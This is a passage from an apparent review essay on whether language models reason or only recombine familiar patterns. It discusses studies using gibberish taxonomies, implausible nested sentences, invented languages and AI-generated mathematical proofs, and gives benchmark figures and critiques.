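GPT-4 judged only 57.6% of the gibberish pairs correctly and GPT-3.5 only 53.9%, with true and false links weighted equally. Guessing would give 50%. GPT-3.5's score also dropped sharply on sets about football and musical instruments. Mai and colleagues conclude that models without further training do not reason over the relations between concepts.

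That goes too far, because some of the questions may have no answer in gibberish. The macaron question can be answered, since the definition calls the twiglomptoroa a becsverdecoroal. But the researchers also tested indirect links, where the connecting category may appear in neither definition. WordNet can also place a thing under a category that its definition barely suggests. For example, it defines a toffee apple as an apple with a candy-like covering but classes it as a sweet and a confection. In English, a model can fill such gaps from what it knows about food. A person reading the gibberish version couldn't, and nobody measured how many of the questions people could answer. The drop shows how much these models depended on familiar terms, but they depended on them partly for genuine knowledge.

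Training Zephyr on half the gibberish concepts about sweets raised its F1 on the remaining links from 0.500 to 0.796. Training on one gibberish topic usually improved its results on another, though training on music made it worse at sweets. Mai and colleagues see signs of reasoning in this transfer, but part of it could come from a simpler rule of answering "yes" if the second term appears in the first term's definition. That rule works well for dictionary entries, much as word overlap worked on MNLI, and a model could follow it without understanding what a category is.

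### Nested sentences with implausible content

Replacing real words with gibberish removes their associations. Researchers can instead keep real words and arrange them so that their associations suggest the wrong answer, as in the HANS sentences about doctors and actors. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (Madhusudan, Chen and Emami, 2025) does this with nested sentences, such as "The cat that the dog chased meowed". The sentences have up to six levels of nesting, each adding a clause inside the previous one.

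Half of the 360 sentences describe ordinary events. The other half have the same grammar but pair each thing with an action typical of something else, as in "The bicycle that the airplane that the train pedaled past whistled at taxied", which means that the train pedalled past the airplane, the airplane whistled at the bicycle, and the bicycle taxied. The researchers wrote 9,720 questions about who did what and what followed from it. A model that works entirely from the grammar should do equally well on both halves.

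The median gap in scores between plausible and implausible sentences was 26.8 points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 22.6 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 14.6 for DeepSeek-V3. Each figure is the median of 36 gaps, one for every combination of depth and question type. But Claude's published averages imply that plausible content helped it by only about 8 points overall. The medians probably measure the size of each gap regardless of which kind of sentence scored higher. The three models did slightly better with implausible sentences on questions about the consequences of an action, for example.

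The easiest questions, such as "What did the cat do?", show the effect more clearly. These are Claude's scores, with and without written reasoning:

| Nested clauses | Plausible | Implausible | Plausible, with reasoning | Implausible, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.2% | 95.4% | 100.0% | 99.2% |
| 3 | 84.1% | 66.9% | 97.9% | 93.4% |
| 6 | 80.9% | 43.0% | 94.6% | 91.9% |

At six levels, the gap between Claude's scores on plausible and implausible sentences was almost 38 points without reasoning and under 3 with it. Claude could evidently work out the structure when it reasoned in writing, but otherwise relied on what usually happens. Reasoning didn't always remove the effect of plausibility. With reasoning, Claude scored 84.1% on plausible sentences and 71.0% on implausible ones in medium-difficulty questions at the same depth, although the two scores were almost equal without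 it.

Part of the gap may come from awkward vocabulary. The implausible sentences contain verbs such as "echolocated" and "trumpeted at", which are hard to follow however the words are arranged. Madhusudan and colleagues reply that a sentence's plausibility depends largely on how often its words occur together, so nobody can vary one and hold the other fixed. Their reply is reasonable, but the same sentences with more common verbs would still have been a useful comparison.

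People struggle with these sentences too. In a pilot with 24 volunteers, accuracy on plausible sentences was 83% at one level, 39% at three levels and 72% at four. Each figure comes from three people answering six questions about a single sentence. That is too little data to support the researchers' claim that people respond to plausibility differently from models.

### Invented languages and the "stochastic parrot"

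Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues introduced the phrase "stochastic parrot" for language models in a 2021 paper. It is now shorthand for the view that these models only recombine wording from their training text. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) tested a strong version of this view, that surface regularities such as which symbols occur together are enough to explain everything a model writes. They described invented languages in a prompt, gave no examples of correct output, and chose rules whose results would look very improbable as ordinary text.

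The first test used letter pairs that are rare in English, such as "qw". In one version, models saw a list of these pairs and had to write a story in a language built from them. In another, they saw the same list but had to write the story in plain English. In a third, they had to write an English story from a prompt that didn't mention the pairs. If models only repeated what was in the prompt, the first two versions would produce similar text. The table gives the median share of rare pairs in the stories, after the researchers removed any surrounding commentary.

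| Model | No list | List, but story in English | Story in the invented language |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0.2% | 56.6% |
| OLMo 2 | 0% | 0.6% | 70.7% |
| Qwen3, with reasoning | 0% | 2.1% | 62.9% |

The models clearly distinguished between using the pairs and having read them. Llama 3, which had not been trained to follow instructions, showed no reliable difference between the two versions with the list.

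In a second task, the models had to add an irrelevant verb to every main verb. When the prompt left "irrelevant" undefined, they tended to add verbs close in meaning to the originals. When it specified unrelated verbs, the similarity fell in every model. The models could use a relation between meanings when instructed to, but by default they still tended to produce verbs that would normally appear near the originals.

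The translation tasks are the best evidence against simple recombination, because they have an answer key. One involved about 15 rules at once. For example, the ending "-qw" marked the past in one language and the future in the other, so a model that copied it would change the tense. Some models produced exact answers. A harder version had about 17 rules and an answer written in symbols that never appeared in the prompt. The median similarity score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.65 for Qwen3 with reasoning, 0.06 for GPT-4o, and 0 for OLMo 2 and Llama 3.

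To translate correctly, a model has to keep track of whose mother owns the cat and whose cat has the father, while every symbol that expresses those relations changes. This is a fair test of recombination, which many philosophers consider essential to having concepts. A single exact answer is also enough to refute the strong claim if the model hadn't been trained on the rules, and searches of eight large training collections found nothing resembling them.

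Zimmerman and colleagues also find that familiar wording still strongly influences the models, whose performance fell most where they could no longer use familiar words and punctuation in familiar ways. Since the same models score highly on standard benchmarks, the researchers suspect that some of those benchmarks lack construct validity. Their results only weakly support that suspicion, because nobody tested people on the same tasks. Most people would probably make mistakes with 17 new rules at once and still understand each one. None of the models tested is among the leading ones of late 2026.

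### Proofs that nobody had written

An open problem in mathematics is also unfamiliar material, because there is no published answer to recall. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, which concerns how sharply waves can focus (OpenAI, *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*). In May, a general-purpose model had settled a problem of Paul Erdős about distances between points. OpenAI had not trained that model specifically for mathematics, according to the company's *model disproves discrete geometry conjecture*. The ideas in such proofs may be less new than the results, although combining known ideas into the first proof of a conjecture is still not recalling the proof. In Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*, the mathematician Melanie Wood pointed to very similar ideas in the literature that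 had gone uncredited. Gebru and Bender (2026), in *Don't be fooled by this summer of AI hype*, argued that the summer's mathematical results were less novel than they looked.

### From invented words to everyday concepts

Whether models "only reproduce patterns" depends on what counts as a pattern. The exact translations and the new proofs contradict the claim that models can only repeat or splice together wordings from their training text. If a pattern can be any regularity, including the fact that two things share six properties, then models do only reproduce patterns, but this is a weak objection because a child who expects sparrows to have the same bones as robins is also using a regularity.

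Experiments can measure how much familiar wording leads a model away from the right answer. On simple questions about deeply nested sentences, familiar wording lowered Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score by 38 points, but most of that drop disappeared when the model could reason in writing.

Mathematics is an incomplete guide to everyday concepts because its terms have exact definitions and a computer can check every step of a proof that uses them. Nobody has a definition of "furniture" that settles whether a rug belongs, and competent speakers disagree about such cases. The taxonomy Sobotka and colleagues invented was as clear-cut as mathematics, with no exceptions, overlapping categories or doubtful members.

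Researchers could build those features into a test. They might describe a family of invented animals that mostly sing, mention that the spotted ones don't, and ask whether a spotted animal, a plain one and one with a single faint spot would sing. A model that understood the category should answer that the first doesn't sing and the second probably does, and should be unsure about the third. Giving people the same test would show how much uncertainty is reasonable. None of the studies here ran such a test.
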